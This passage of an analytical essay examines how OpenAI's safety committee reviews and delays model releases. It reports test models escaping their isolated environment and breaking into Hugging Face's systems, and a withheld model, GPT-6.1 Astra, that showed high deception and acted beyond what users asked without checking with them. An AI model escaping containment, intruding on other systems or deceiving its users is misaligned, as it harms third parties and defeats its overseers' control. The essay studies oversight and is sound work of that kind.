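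That uncertainty is a weakness in the board's procedure. Anyone entitled to know should be able to look up whether a model needed approval, who decided that, and what the vote was. A company could also use a technical control to stop engineers from opening a model to outside users until someone other than the chief executive confirms the vote. When two companies share a model, the control has to cover both, or one can release what the other is still reviewing.

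Review alone doesn't guarantee a careful decision either. Lopatto reported that Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests they were still somewhat careless, even though the board's approval was meant to show that a model was ready.

### Harm before a launch vote

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was OpenAI's most serious recent incident, and it happened before there was any launch to vote on.

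*Not For Private Gain* describes several chances to stop the tests. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cybersecurity tests three days later. The agents then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, and OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

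The Safety and Security Committee's remit covers model development as well as release, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, although its members work part-time. The campaign criticizes OpenAI's restructuring, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its dates for the incident come largely from OpenAI's account.

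Even a unanimous committee with a low halt threshold can't stop something it hasn't heard about. To use the three days between the server crash and the decision to resume testing, the company would have needed a rule that such a crash automatically pauses the tests until the committee, or someone acting for it, agrees to restart them. This rule would turn the decision into an approval vote and make the default outcome safer, but it would also interrupt research for false alarms, so the company would have to define which incidents count.

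OpenAI has since moved some of its checks to earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate controls for research, staff use and public release. The company now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

### Two formal delays and many questions

The Safety and Security Committee has slowed some releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", Field and Lopatto reported. He said that its members had many other times asked for information or more data before their final review, and that this had also delayed models. According to Kolter, nobody at the company pushed back.

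These are the only known cases of an AI company's safety committee formally delaying its models, and nearly every detail needed to judge the rule is missing. Kolter's quoted testimony doesn't name the models or give the length of the delays or any vote counts. It also doesn't show whether the company fixed a problem during the delays or simply waited. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved", but didn't say whether lifting the delay takes another vote. If it does, a two-to-two split would leave the delay in place.

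The informal delays may be more revealing. A member can delay a launch without a majority by asking for another test, provided the company answers before it launches. She doesn't have to accuse anyone of recklessness, and her colleagues don't have to take sides. In the minutes of Israeli company boards, directors similarly asked for information far more often than they voted a proposal down. Counting only formal votes would therefore understate what such a committee does.

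Questions can delay a launch only while the company is willing to wait for the answers, and a determined executive could reply with a thick file the night before the release. Outsiders would also have no record to examine. One member could hold up a model for weeks over a trivial point, or the committee could drop a serious concern after an unsatisfactory answer, and a list of votes would not show either. The committee could keep the advantages of questions by recording each one, the date of the reply and whether the member who asked was satisfied.

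OpenAI may not have pushed back because it respects the committee's judgment, or because the committee asked only for delays that did little harm to the company's business. Kolter was also describing his own committee's work, at a trial where OpenAI was a defendant accused of neglecting its mission. His account is probably accurate, since he was under oath and gave a specific number, but it doesn't show what would happen if the committee tried to stop a release that executives badly wanted.

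### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. The head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) explained in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. Ray (2026) added in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

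There is no public evidence that the safety committee voted on the delay, though it looks like the outcome such a committee exists to produce. Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised, and the company's explanation came from an employee. Paul Christiano had joined the committee earlier that month, so he could have taken part in any vote.

The staff may have stopped the model before it reached the committee. If so, the committee's voting threshold affected the decision only indirectly, if at all. Employees who expect a strict review have a reason to hold back a model they think would fail it. The committee may instead have asked questions that led the staff to the same conclusion, as Kolter says had happened before. Or it may have voted to halt the release and let the company announce the decision as its own.

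If the staff acted alone, the decision depended on people the company employs and can replace, and future management might choose differently. If the committee forced the delay, it was able to hold back a flagship product weeks before the planned release. An outsider who credits the committee without knowing which happened could conclude that its current rules are strong enough when nobody had tested them.

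The timing also makes the case a weak test of the committee's strength. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions. Altman had joined other executives in calling for a slowdown, and the announcement came a day before industry leaders were due to meet President Trump at the White House. A delay was still commercially costly, but releasing a model with known problems that week would have been unusually embarrassing. A vote to hold back a model while rivals were pressing ahead and there was little public scrutiny would be stronger evidence.

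OpenAI could remove much of the doubt without revealing dangerous details. When it withholds or delays a model, it could state whether the committee voted, how many members took part and how the vote split. It could also state what must change before the committee reviews the model again. If the model were later released, outsiders could then tell whether the company had met that condition or the committee had relaxed it.
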